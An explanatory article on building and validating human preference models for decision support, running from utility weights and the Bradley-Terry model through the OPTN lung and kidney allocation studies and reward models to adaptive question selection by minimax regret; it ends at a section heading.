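# Eliciting and validating human preferences for AI decision support

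## What a preference model is and how decision support uses one

A preference model is a formal description of what a person or group wants, used to predict which of two or more options they would choose. Preference elicitation means asking people questions to build such a model. Decision support systems, which are software that recommends or ranks options for someone who has to decide, need one because the facts alone rarely settle what to recommend. For example, two patients with the same test results can reasonably want different treatments. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) described applications ranging from product websites to clinical decisions, and pointed out that preferences can vary widely between users even when everything else about a decision stays the same.

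### Options, attributes and weights

Suppose a person wants to rent a flat, and a website offers to rank the available ones. The flats are the options, and they differ in only two attributes, or measured features: monthly rent, which ranges from €900 to €1,500, and the commute to work, which ranges from 10 to 60 minutes. The person wants less of both, so a flat with a lower rent and a shorter commute is better. The software still has to learn how much extra rent this person would pay to shorten the commute by a minute.

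A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. A linear utility function does this by weighting and adding. First rescale each attribute so that 0 stands for the worst value on offer and 1 for the best, then multiply each by its weight and sum:

u(x) = w·x = (weight of rent × rescaled rent) + (weight of commute × rescaled commute)

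Here x is the list of an option's rescaled attributes and w the list of weights. With a weight of 5 for rent and 2.5 for the commute, three flats come out like this:

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Rescaled rent | Rescaled commute | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,050 | 50 min | 0.75 | 0.2 | 4.25 |
| B | €1,350 | 20 min | 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.25 |
| C | €1,500 | 35 min | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The software would recommend A. The weights also imply how much rent this person would trade for a shorter commute. Moving from the highest rent to the lowest saves €600 and adds 5 to the utility, while moving from the longest commute to the shortest saves 50 minutes and adds 2.5. One minute of commuting is therefore worth €6 of monthly rent to this person.

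A weight is meaningful only for a particular range of its attribute. If the listings came to include flats at €2,100, the range of rents would double, and the weight on rent would also have to double for a minute to stay worth €6. People tend not to make that adjustment when they state an attribute's importance directly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments on three ways of obtaining weights. Directly stated importance did not change with the range, so "How important is rent to you, from 1 to 10?" is a poor question for fitting a linear model. Weights from questions about trade-offs, or about the swing from an attribute's worst level to its best, changed with the range, but less than the theory requires.

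Adding up the parts is also an assumption. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) describes a house buyer who values extra space in a cheap house, because there is money left to throw parties in it, but not in an expensive one, where it only means more cleaning. No fixed number of points for space fits that buyer. Health economists have a similar problem with length and quality of life. They multiply the two instead of adding them, because extending a life by zero years is worth nothing however good the health.

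### From utilities to answers

The example started from known weights, but in practice the software does not have them. Typically the person does not know them either, as Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) note of a similar house-rental case in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*. One way to infer the weights is pairwise comparison, in which the software shows the person two options and asks which they prefer. Each answer narrows the range of possible weights. Someone who picks flat A over flat B has declined to pay €300 a month to save 30 minutes, so a minute is worth at most €10 to them. If they would pay €120 for the same 30 minutes, a minute is worth at least €4.

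This reasoning assumes that people never answer wrongly. They do, and mostly when the options are close: Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, note that answers are most reliable far from the point where a person is indifferent and most error-prone right around it. A choice model is an assumption about how a person's utilities turn into answers, including their errors. The Bradley-Terry model is the standard starting point:

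P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u<sub>A</sub> − u<sub>B</sub>)))

Two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and the probability of choosing the one with higher utility approaches 100% as the gap widens. Flats A and B differ by 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that the person picks A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Flats A and C differ by 3, and the same calculation gives a 95% probability of picking A. A weakness of the formula is that it depends only on the gap in utility, not on how easy the comparison is. B is both cheaper and closer to work than C, so a careful reader would never choose C, yet the utility difference of 2 leaves C a 12% chance.

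Adding 10 to every utility changes no predictions, but multiplying the utilities does. For example, doubling both weights raises the probability of choosing A over B from 73% to 88%, although the ranking of the flats and the €6 per minute stay the same. In this model, the ratio of the weights represents what the person wants, and their overall size represents how consistently the person chooses.

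Ernst Zermelo worked out the formula in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty justifications for it. One of the more intuitive, from 1955, is that the model follows from requiring odds to multiply along a chain. If the odds of A over B are 2.7 to 1 and those of B over C are 7.4 to 1, the odds of A over C should be about 20 to 1.

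The model also needs few parameters. A full table of choice probabilities among 100 flats has 4,950 free parameters, one for each pair, while Bradley-Terry has only 99. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), this simplification prevents the model from representing preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, though other choice models can.

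### Asking people and watching what they do

The website could infer the person's preferences from the listings they open, the viewings they book and the lease they sign, instead of asking questions. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and preferences that people report in answer to questions "stated". *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) credits Paul Samuelson's 1938 work for revealed preference theory, which sets out how rational people's choices must be for anyone to recover a utility function from them.

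Behaviour can misrepresent what a person prefers, even though it is easy to collect and has real consequences for them. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, gives the example of a smart pantry whose owner eats Doritos whenever there are some. The software infers that the owner prefers Doritos, but the owner would rather eat something healthier and gives in out of habit. The chapter also mentions studies in which doctors' prescribing changed over the day as they tired. A model fitted to the afternoon's prescriptions would treat the effects of fatigue as medical judgement.

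A lease also shows only what the person settled for among the flats available to them, perhaps after three landlords had turned them down. And because flats differ in many ways at once, one lease cannot show whether the person chose the flat for its rent or its balcony.

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems, because a question can compare flats that never come on the market together and vary only rent and commute. But the answers can be unreliable. Chajewska, Koller and Parr report that people find utility questions hard and need training, that many still contradict themselves afterwards, and that different questioning techniques give very different results for the same person. People lose nothing by answering wrongly about an imaginary flat, and some of their answers would be different a week later. Questions about rent and commuting also can't reveal a strong dislike of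 ground-floor flats.

### One person or many

Some uses need only a model of a group. Stanford's *Human Preference Models* gives the example of the economist Daniel McFadden, who used choice models to predict demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it was built. A transit planner wants to know how many people will ride, and errors about individuals can cancel out in the total.

Differences between users do not cancel out when the software advises one renter. Suppose half of the website's users would pay €2 a month to save a minute and the other half would pay €10. A single model that uses the average, €6, matches neither group, and it gives half of the users the wrong advice whenever saving a minute costs between €2 and €10 a month.

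Chajewska and colleagues report that clinicians often used one "universal" utility function for all patients, which led to a uniform recommendation of prenatal testing for women over 35. The tests detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage. The researchers found that the best choice depended considerably on how a woman felt about each of those outcomes, so a uniform rule was bound to serve some women badly.

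A group that must make one decision together also has to combine its members' preferences. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, observed this problem in environmental disputes, where the parties want very different things. Stanford's *Aggregation* shows that different voting rules can produce different winners from the same individual rankings, so choosing a rule is itself a value judgement.

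### From decision analysis to machine learning

*Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) is the classic statement of multi-attribute utility theory. Its methods relied on long interviews. In a standard gamble, for instance, the interviewer offers a choice between getting an outcome for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and varies the odds until the person is indifferent. The interviewer then repeats this for each of the other outcomes, and the prenatal testing problem had more than 70 outcomes in total.

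Around 2000, AI researchers stopped trying to elicit a complete utility function and instead sought enough information to make a good decision. Chajewska and colleagues began with a probability distribution over the utility functions a new patient might have, which could come from a database of earlier patients. At each step, their program computed the best strategy under the current distribution, asked the question with the greatest expected benefit to the decision, and updated the distribution. It stopped once the expected loss from its recommendation fell below a set threshold. Boutilier assigned a penalty to each question and planned whole sequences of them, because a program that considers one question at a time will stop too early when only two answers together could change its recommendation. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and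 Boutilier used no probabilities and chose questions to reduce the largest possible loss from a recommendation.

All these methods assume that preferences take some mathematical form. *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling* (Allen, Chen and colleagues, 2015) criticized how researchers justified that assumption. Researchers usually picked a model that was easy to compute with, assumed that it described people accurately, and checked it against records of past choices. The paper argued that this check is not enough, because researchers can introduce bias when they clean the records, mistake a correlation for a cause, or test a model in a different context from the one that produced the data.

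In the flat-hunter example, past leases contain few cheap flats with short commutes, because rents in most cities fall with distance from the centre. A model could therefore predict those leases well even if its weights on rent and commute were quite wrong. An experimenter can vary the two separately. Allen and colleagues wanted controlled experiments of this kind, with psychologists involved, to test whether people's preferences are consistent with a given model. They set out a design for one, largely to show how many obstacles it faces. Mattei, who co-wrote that 2015 paper, later argued in *Closing the Loop* (2020) that data, working systems and human interaction deserve the same standing in the field as theoretical results.

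### Reward models

Training language models has since raised the same problem on a much larger scale. A reward model is a preference model, usually a neural network, that developers use to train another AI system. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The network gives each response a score, and the developers adjust the network until the Bradley-Terry formula, with these scores as the utilities, predicts the annotators' choices as well as possible. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Fang and colleagues write the reward model as a Bradley-Terry model whose utility is a learned function of the prompt and response.

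The network has a vast number of parameters instead of two weights, and none of them stands for a named attribute, so nobody can read off the equivalent of €6 a minute. It also usually pools many annotators' answers into one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for whatever influences those answers but is missing from the model's input. An annotator's expertise could be an example.

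The doubts about validity also apply to reward models. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture, traces the single score to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947, which shows that one utility function can represent preferences that meet certain conditions. The lecture concludes that annotators meet essentially none of these conditions, since their preferences drift during the work and depend on how the question is framed. The score can still be useful, because a model can predict most choices even when its assumptions are false, but someone has to measure how well it does so. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF Is a Social Science Problem* goes further and argues that developers should establish whether they have measured preferences at all before they combine them, or they may be treating noise as human values. A renter can ignore a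 bad recommendation, but a reward model's errors affect the behaviour of a system, most of whose users never answered any of the questions.

### The steps of the work

Morton divides a decision analysis into nine steps, from establishing its aims to testing how sensitive the result is, and advises analysts to plan who takes part in each. For publicly funded research, for example, scientists might score the projects while stakeholder representatives set the weights. A system that learns from people's answers needs a similar plan for who frames the problem, who answers the questions, and who does the checking, correcting and oversight.

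| Step | What people do |
|---|---|
| Decide whom to ask, about which options and attributes | Framing: those whom the decision affects, and experts, say what matters |
| Choose the questions and when to stop | Answering: to a fixed program or to a language model that conducts the interview |
| Check the answers | Checking: respondents repeat or explain some of their choices |
| Fit a model | Analysts pick a utility function and a choice model |
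| Test the model | Checking: respondents make new choices, which analysts compare with its predictions |
| Show people their model | Correcting: respondents change what is wrong |
| Put the model to use | Overseeing: someone accountable watches the recommendations and can overrule them |

Building a preference model often involves returning to an earlier step. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (Allen, Moussa and Liu, 2019) describes a framework in which the user supplies some choices, sees the resulting model as a diagram and comments on it. The software then revises the model, and the cycle repeats until the user ends it.

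## Deciding whom to ask, about what, and in what form

Someone looking for a flat both makes the decision and lives with the result, so the software should ask that person. With organ transplants, however, doctors and hospitals decide, patients gain or lose, specialists know the medical facts, and the public donates the organs. Kidney and lung transplants are therefore good examples of how much a study's design matters.

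### Whom to ask

In 2020 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules for distributing donated organs, was designing a points score to rank lung patients. It invited professionals, patients and the public to judge how much six attributes should count: medical urgency, survival after the transplant, biological difficulty of finding a match, being under 18, having donated an organ in the past, and the ease of getting the lungs to the patient. According to Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, 196 people took part. The old rules already balanced urgency against survival, and the groups disagreed about that balance:

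| Who set the balance | Urgency | Survival after transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 67% | 33% |
| OPTN's lung committee | about 75% | about 25% |
| Transplant hospital professionals | 56% | 44% |
| General public | 36% | 64% |

Only about ten respondents were from the general public, so the last row is weak evidence of what Americans want. Part of the gap also came from how people read the question, which defined survival as living for one year after the transplant. OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) for October 15 records a suspicion that outside respondents were thinking of a longer period. On October 21, committee members said they had answered for one year and would have answered differently for long-term survival (OPTN, *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary*, 2020). The chair pointed out that nearly all recipients live for a year, so the one-year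 figure barely distinguishes between patients. The score approved for clinical use in March 2023 uses five-year survival instead (*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*).

Pooling all the responses in a simple average would have favoured the views of hospital professionals, who made up 44% of respondents. Alcorn also gave an average that counted each of six groups equally, but this gave about eight tissue-matching specialists as much weight as about 86 hospital professionals. The weighting matters when a small group has unusual views. Staff of the organizations that recover organs, for example, ranked past donors first among the six attributes, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Recruitment also affected the results. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. OPTN's staff replied that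 informed participants mattered more than a large sample.

Expertise may help people answer factual questions more than moral ones. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested their method with online workers but warned that a real system would need to consult patients, donors, surgeons and policymakers. They wanted respondents to have expert advice on facts, such as the prognosis for someone whose skin cancer is in remission, but doubted that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. Some doctors seem to agree. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, cite earlier research in which kidney specialists prioritized patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers.

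It makes sense to take facts from experts and value judgements from the people affected, or from the public where it has a stake. Analysts should keep each group's answers separate until they have seen how far the groups differ.

### Decisions or outcomes

Freedman and colleagues asked people about individual decisions. In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the researchers wanted a way to choose among them. They described patients by age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other illness (none, or skin cancer in remission), which gives eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. For every pair, 289 people said which patient should get the kidney. The 30-year-old light drinker with no other illness won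 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6%.

The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gave the top patient a score of 1 and the runner-up 0.24. The gap reflects how reliably respondents chose the first over the second, and doesn't mean they thought saving the first was four times as important. The researchers also hadn't asked whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. They therefore used the scores only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants.

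The researchers simulated five years of matching, with and without the scores. About 62% of pairs found a match either way, but with the scores the most favoured patients found one nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient or a type AB donor. Respondents could not have foreseen this, because the survey never mentioned blood type. The exact scores mattered little. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the matches hardly changed.

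*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that questions about individual decisions confuse means with ends. Someone who picks the sicker of two patients may do so because they want fewer people to die waiting. A simulation can test whether repeating that choice thousands of times would reduce deaths, but the respondent can only guess. One participant in the lung exercise wrote that always treating the sickest first would mean harder and costlier illness before transplants and worse results after them. This is a forecast as much as a preference, and if the forecast is wrong, so is the weight the participant gave to urgency.

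The alternative is to ask about the results of the whole system, for example whether an extra half-year of life per donated organ would justify a slightly lower transplant rate. An optimization program can then search for the allocation rule that comes closest to what people want, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for heart transplants. Respondents don't have to predict anything, and their answers remain usable if the supply of organs or the medical options change.

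The main objection is that people may care about how a system treats individuals, not only about its totals. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney, and sorted their reasons into six kinds. Four concern results: benefit to the patient, urgency, the number of other people who gain, and whether the patient will look after the new kidney. The other two are hard to capture in totals. Some interviewees wanted to give lower priority to patients who had behaved irresponsibly in the past, whatever that implied for the future. Many thought it unfair to penalize patients for factors they could not control, even factors that affected the chance of success. Similarly, one member of the lung committee was comfortable with a 14-year-old getting lungs ahead of a 50-year-old who would live longer with them, because the older patient had already had 50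 years.

Designers can express some of these concerns as outcomes, for instance by reporting the transplant rate among disadvantaged patients. Other concerns are harder to express this way. Some interviewees thought that those who had waited longest had a claim for that reason alone, but two policies could match in how many people they save from each group even if only one follows the order in which patients joined the queue.

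The two kinds of question can be combined. Freedman and colleagues began by asking which attributes a policy morally should and should not consider. Almost all of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without prompting. Designers can use such answers to limit what an allocation rule may consider, then ask about outcomes to choose between the remaining rules.

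### Which attributes to include

People rarely produce a complete list of what matters to them. Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy should take into account. Age came up 80 times, health behaviour such as diet and drug use 53 times, general health 44, dependents 18 and criminal record 9. The researchers kept the top three. They acknowledged that the counts reflect what came to mind in a medical survey, and that perhaps 30 of the 100 would have said criminal record should count if asked directly. Their instructions also gave age as an example, which probably raised its count.

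The interviews by Keswani and colleagues give a rough idea of how much an open question misses. Three of the 20 participants brought up patients' lifestyle themselves. When the interviewer asked about past smoking and drinking, eight more said it was relevant. An open question alone would therefore have identified only about a quarter of those who considered lifestyle relevant. Another participant first dismissed working hours after the transplant as irrelevant, but when comparing a specific pair of patients, decided that they mattered as a sign of quality of life.

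People can still think about an attribute that a survey leaves out. Two interviewees said that a patient's dependents count only if they are young, and used the patient's age as a clue. If a survey shows the patient's age and number of dependents but not the dependents' ages, part of the weight on the patient's age reflects the importance of having small children. The model will then mispredict people's preferences about a 30-year-old who supports an elderly parent.

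Even a list with the right attributes can miss how people use them:

- **Thresholds.** Some interviewees cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.
- **Reasons.** Interviewees valued waiting time for different reasons: as a sign of urgency, as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, or because a queue should be fair. These reasons agree for most patients and conflict for someone who has waited long but is stable.
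- **Circumstances.** Several participants would count obesity against a patient who was responsible for it, but not against one with a genetic condition.
- **Missing facts.** Four participants wanted more information before settling a close case, and said that it might change their choice.

Together, these findings suggest starting with an open question, then showing a prepared list, then trying a few comparisons while asking people to explain their reasoning. The trial comparisons are worth the time because they brought out considerations that the first two steps had missed. However, adding every attribute that anyone mentions is not a solution, because many interviewees discarded some to make the choice manageable even with only six on the screen.

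### Why a weight needs a range

As the flat example showed, a weight holds only for a particular range of its attribute. Suppose a respondent gives equal weight to life years gained and distance from the donor. If patients differ by up to 10 years and 100 miles, one year is worth 10 miles. If patients in the next group differ by at most 2 years but still by up to 100 miles, the same weights make one year worth 50 miles, and the system would send an organ five times as far to gain a year.

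*A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much each attribute counted under the old rules, which divided the country into zones around the donor's hospital. Under those rules, a desperately ill patient 251 nautical miles away ranked below a much healthier one within 250. The study used 6,466 ranked lists of patients from 2018 to find the points formula that best reproduced them. In that formula, each point of medical priority, on a scale up to about 96, adds 0.040 to a patient's score, and each nautical mile from the donor's hospital subtracts 0.007.

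They measured an attribute's importance by multiplying these numbers by the attribute's range. The farthest patient was 4,415 nautical miles away, so distance could change a score by 30.9 points, compared with 3.8 for medical priority, 2.0 for blood type and 1.6 for age. Distance therefore accounts for 81% of the total. If the range stopped at 1,000 nautical miles, the same formula would give distance 48%, even though 25 points of medical priority would still make up for 143 nautical miles.

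Alcorn's report compares this 81% with the 10% that participants gave to efficient placement, though a footnote explains how much of the 81% is due to the extreme distances. Percentages like these are hard to compare, but OPTN's staff made the comparison clearer by converting the weights into exchange rates. Under the old rules, one day less of expected survival on the waiting list counted as much as being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. The public exercise implied 27 nautical miles and the committee's own answers implied 47, so both groups wanted distance to count for far less than it had.

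The exchange rates also showed that respondents had not known what they were agreeing to. One committee member found the rates unsettling and said their answers would have been different if the comparisons had included numbers. The committee planned to repeat the exercise two days later.

Anyone who asks for weights should therefore state the worst and best level of each attribute in the question. Even then, people tend to adjust too little for the range, so they should also see the exchange rates their answers imply and have a chance to change their answers.

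### The form of the question

The lung exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people judge how much more important one attribute is than another. A score of 1 means equal importance and 9 means extreme importance, and the method treats each score as a ratio of weights. Five ratios would be enough to calculate the weights of six attributes, but participants judged all 15 pairs, which could also reveal contradictions in their answers. They took about eight minutes on average, including one extra question about transport.

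The method's weakness is that the software treats people's verbal judgements as ratios. A participant who picks a 3, which the exercise labelled "moderate", may not mean three times as important. The scale can also force participants to contradict themselves. Someone who rates urgency 3 against biology and biology 4 against distance should, to be consistent, rate urgency 12 against distance, but the scale ends at 9.

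The main alternatives differ in how much they reveal and how they go wrong:

| Format | What one answer reveals | Effort | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two options is better | Low | People decide on one prominent attribute or count advantages |
| Rating | A level for one option | Low per answer | The person's use of the scale drifts |
| Ranking four options | One of 24 orders, which settles six pairs | Moderate | People must invent differences if ties are not allowed |
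| Ratio judgement | A ratio between two weights | High | Words and numbers mean different things to different people |
| Trade-off matching | The exact point at which two options are equal | High | People underweight the most important attribute compared with when they choose |
| Free text | Reasons and missing attributes | High to write and to analyse | People mention what comes to mind, and rarely say how much it counts |

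People find it hard to put exact numbers on their preferences. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, give the example of having to say that 30 days of holiday are 2.5 times as good as 28. In the kidney interviews, many participants said that weighing attributes came closest to how they decided, but they could only say which weighed more. Explicit trade-offs can also put people off. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a study in which users were less willing to accept decision support software after it had forced them to make such trade-offs, but point out that the resulting decisions were not necessarily worse. In their own first experiment, people liked undemanding formats, but among formats that let them express more, effort did not predict how much they liked them. People may therefore accept a harder question if it lets them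 say what they mean.

Pairwise choices are easier, partly because people can take shortcuts. One interviewee gave one patient three points for having three advantages and the other two points for having two. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) calls this the tallying heuristic. It ignores the size of each advantage, so someone who uses it will seem to care as much about a small gain in life years as about a large one. Varying the size of the differences across questions helps to reveal when people are using it.

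Discrete choice experiments, which ask people to choose between fully described options, at least show them the numbers. OPTN's staff considered one for the lung project but decided against it because they thought it worked less well with patients. But some patients found the chosen format stressful and felt that they were playing God. After seeing the exchange rates, the unsettled committee member suggested moving closer to a discrete choice experiment.

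### When two formats give opposite answers

Which option a person seems to prefer can depend on how the question is asked. Given a choice between a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of winning €95, many people choose the first bet. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people put a higher price on the second. No single utility function can account for both answers. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated such preference reversals in 1971. A common explanation is that, because a price is a sum of money, people setting one start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds.

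Something similar happens without gambling. Suppose a renter compares a flat that costs €1,000 a month and is 50 minutes from work with one that is 20 minutes away. Asked to match the two by naming a rent that would make the second flat equally good, the renter says €1,250, so they should prefer it at €1,200. Yet when offered the second flat at €1,200, they choose the cheaper one because rent matters most to them. Pommeranz and colleagues describe this as the prominence effect and cite three studies in which people gave the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching.

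Neither answer is necessarily the true preference. For a system that will choose between options, choice questions are the natural starting point because they resemble the eventual task. A system that will set prices or compensation needs matching questions. When the stakes are high, designers can present some trade-offs in both formats and ask people to reconsider those on which their answers conflict.

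### An experiment with six interfaces

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and published in October 2026) compared formats directly. Participants guided a program that either summarized news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. In each round the program showed one or more results for the participant to judge, and from the fifth round it used the earlier judgements to propose better results. From then on, participants could stop once they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

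Each participant used one of six interfaces: a slider for a single result, a choice between two results, several sliders side by side, a ranking without ties, a ranking with ties, or a hybrid in which people placed results on a labelled scale from "terrible" to "excellent". The researchers collected data from 635 people and excluded 275, for reasons such as answering too fast or giving inconsistent personal details. That left 360 people, or 30 for each interface in each task.

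The single slider did worst in both tasks, taking people more rounds than choosing between two results or using several sliders. Pairs took the least time per round, though for the summaries longer lists took no more time per result. In the photograph task, participants felt they had given clearer feedback with the hybrid (about 83 points out of 100) than with pairs (about 69), but there was no such difference for the summaries.

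The paper recommends the hybrid when a system can ask only a few questions, and pairs when speed matters most. With photographs, the hybrid led to higher estimated utility than pairs or either plain ranking, but with text summaries it did no better than the plain rankings and, by the paper's own figures, worse than pairs. These estimates are hard to compare because they came from participants' answers in different formats and from different optimization methods. The task was also to find one good result, whereas decision support often needs weights that hold across many options. The case against rating one item at a time is stronger because it does not depend on those estimates.

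### Ties, "I don't know" and order

A pairwise question can include a third answer, such as "too close to call", which also gives information about the person's preferences. In the earlier example, a renter who picks flat A over flat B shows that a minute of commuting is worth at most €10 a month to them, while calling the two flats equal would show that it is worth about €10.

Without an option to mark a tie, people who see no difference have to invent one or avoid choosing. Every interface in the study by Ou and colleagues had an "I don't know" button. In the summary task, the researchers' statistical model implies that people pressed it about six times as often when they had to rank without ties as when ties were allowed. Many of them had presumably judged the results equally good. A survey should therefore offer separate answers for "equally good" and "I can't tell", because the first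 is evidence about the person's weights and the second suggests that they need more information.

Analysts also have to decide how to use ties. Ou and colleagues' optimization program discarded them, and so lost any information they held. Ties can also affect a test of the model. A linear utility function almost never gives two options exactly the same utility, so if a tie means exact equality, the model gets nearly every tie wrong. Zilberstein and colleagues' models predicted 76% of new answers with ties counted this way and 80% without the 12 ties. It is more realistic to treat a tie as a difference in utility below some small threshold, set before looking at the results.

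The position of the options should not matter either. Cousins and colleagues formally require the probability of choosing A to be the same whether it comes first or second. But respondents may favour whatever is at the top of the screen. Freedman and colleagues showed the 28 pairs in random order and reversed the positions of the two patients for half of the participants, so that any such habit would cancel out in the group's average.

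That design is less suitable for modeling one person. Each participant saw the patients in the same arrangement throughout, and for one half of the sample, the patient the researchers expected to be more popular was usually on top. A participant in that half who always clicked on the upper patient would have seemed to have firm, conventional views. For individual models, the software should randomize positions for each question and repeat a few pairs with positions swapped.

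## Choosing each next question and knowing when to stop

Fifteen flats make 105 pairs, because n options make n(n − 1)/2. Participants in the lung exercise took about eight minutes to judge 15 pairs, so 105 would take them nearly an hour. Most surveys ask for only about ten comparisons to avoid tiring people, as Vayanos, Ye and colleagues note in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020). Ten can be enough to recommend a single flat, since the software doesn't have to rank the bad flats against each other.

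Adaptive elicitation means choosing each question based on the answers so far. The software keeps track of the weights that fit those answers. For every pair it could show next, it calculates how each possible answer would change those weights and what it would then recommend. It asks the most useful question, updates the weights and repeats until it meets a stopping rule. Methods differ mainly in how they define usefulness and handle wrong answers.

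### An example with three options

Suppose three options have scores out of 10 on two attributes: A has (10, 2), B has (3, 8) and C has (7, 6). Let w be the weight on the first attribute and 1 − w the weight on the second, where w can be anything from 0 to 1. The utilities are:

u<sub>A</sub> = 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

u<sub>B</sub> = 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

u<sub>C</sub> = 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w

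B is best for someone whose w is below 1/3, A for someone whose w is above 4/7, and C for everyone in between.

Because w is unknown, any option the software recommends may be worth less to the person than the best one. An option's maximum regret is its largest possible shortfall in utility against the best option, over all the weights that fit the answers so far. For C, the worst case is w = 1, where A is worth 10 and C is worth 7, so C's maximum regret is 3. Maximum regret is 6 for A and 7 for B, so C is the safest recommendation before the first question.

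Now suppose the software asks the person to choose between A and B, which are equally good at w = 6/13, or about 0.46. If the person picks A, w must be at least 0.46. The safest recommendation is then A, and the worst case is w = 0.46, where C would be better by 10/13, or about 0.77. If the person picks B, the safest recommendation is B, and again C could be better by at most 0.77. The same calculation for the other two questions gives:

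| Question | If the person picks the first | If the person picks the second | Maximum regret after the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | Recommend A, regret up to 0.77 | Recommend B, regret up to 0.77 | 0.77 |
| A or C? | Recommend A, regret 0 | Recommend B, regret up to 1.43 | 1.43 |
| B or C? | Recommend B, regret 0 | Recommend A, regret up to 1.67 | 1.67 |

The best question leaves out C, the current recommendation. The "current solution" strategy, a common shortcut, would miss this question because it always compares the current recommendation with the option that causes its maximum regret, which here means asking about C and A.

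Some recommendations in the table would puzzle a user. For example, someone who says they prefer C to A is told to take B, because their w might be close to 0, where B beats C by 2, while C can beat B by at most 1.43. The arithmetic is right, but few people would trust software that ignored the option they had just picked. In this case, asking one more question would solve the problem.

The table also covers only one question at a time, so choosing from it can be short-sighted. After "A or B?", the software always needs a second question to be sure of the best option. After "A or C?", it can stop if the person picks A. If every value of w is equally likely and people answer correctly, finding the best option takes an average of 1.57 questions when starting with "A or C?" and 2 when starting with "A or B?".

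*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses questions by looking several steps ahead. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing software that explores promising sequences of moves in more depth than others. Here the moves are the questions and the person's possible answers. Because the number of sequences grows so fast, the program updates the weights with an approximation that takes less than a second. In computational tests with a limited number of questions, it reduced uncertainty more than simpler rules did.

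### Cutting away weights

If a person prefers option x to option y, their weights must satisfy w·(x − y) ≥ 0, and this inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two. With two attributes, the cut is a point on a line, as in the example. With three it is a line across a triangle, and with more it is a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions. In the early 2000s, marketing researchers developed "polyhedral" methods for choosing the question whose cut will shrink the remaining region most. If each cut halves the region, ten cuts leave less than a thousandth of it.

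A cut can shrink the region without improving the recommendation, because the weights it removes may lead to the same choice as the weights it keeps. Minimax regret methods, such as Wang and Boutilier's, instead score a cut by how much it lowers the maximum regret of the best available recommendation.

Vayanos and colleagues also consider a different aim, maximizing the utility that the recommended option guarantees even under the least favourable weights, and show that the best questions depend on the aim. In the example, C guarantees a utility of 6 before any question is asked. Asking "B or C?" raises the guarantee to 6.33 whichever way the person answers, while the other two questions can leave it at 6. "B or C?" is therefore the best question for raising the guarantee, although it is the worst for reducing regret. A designer has to choose between these aims before optimizing the questions.

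### Allowing for wrong answers

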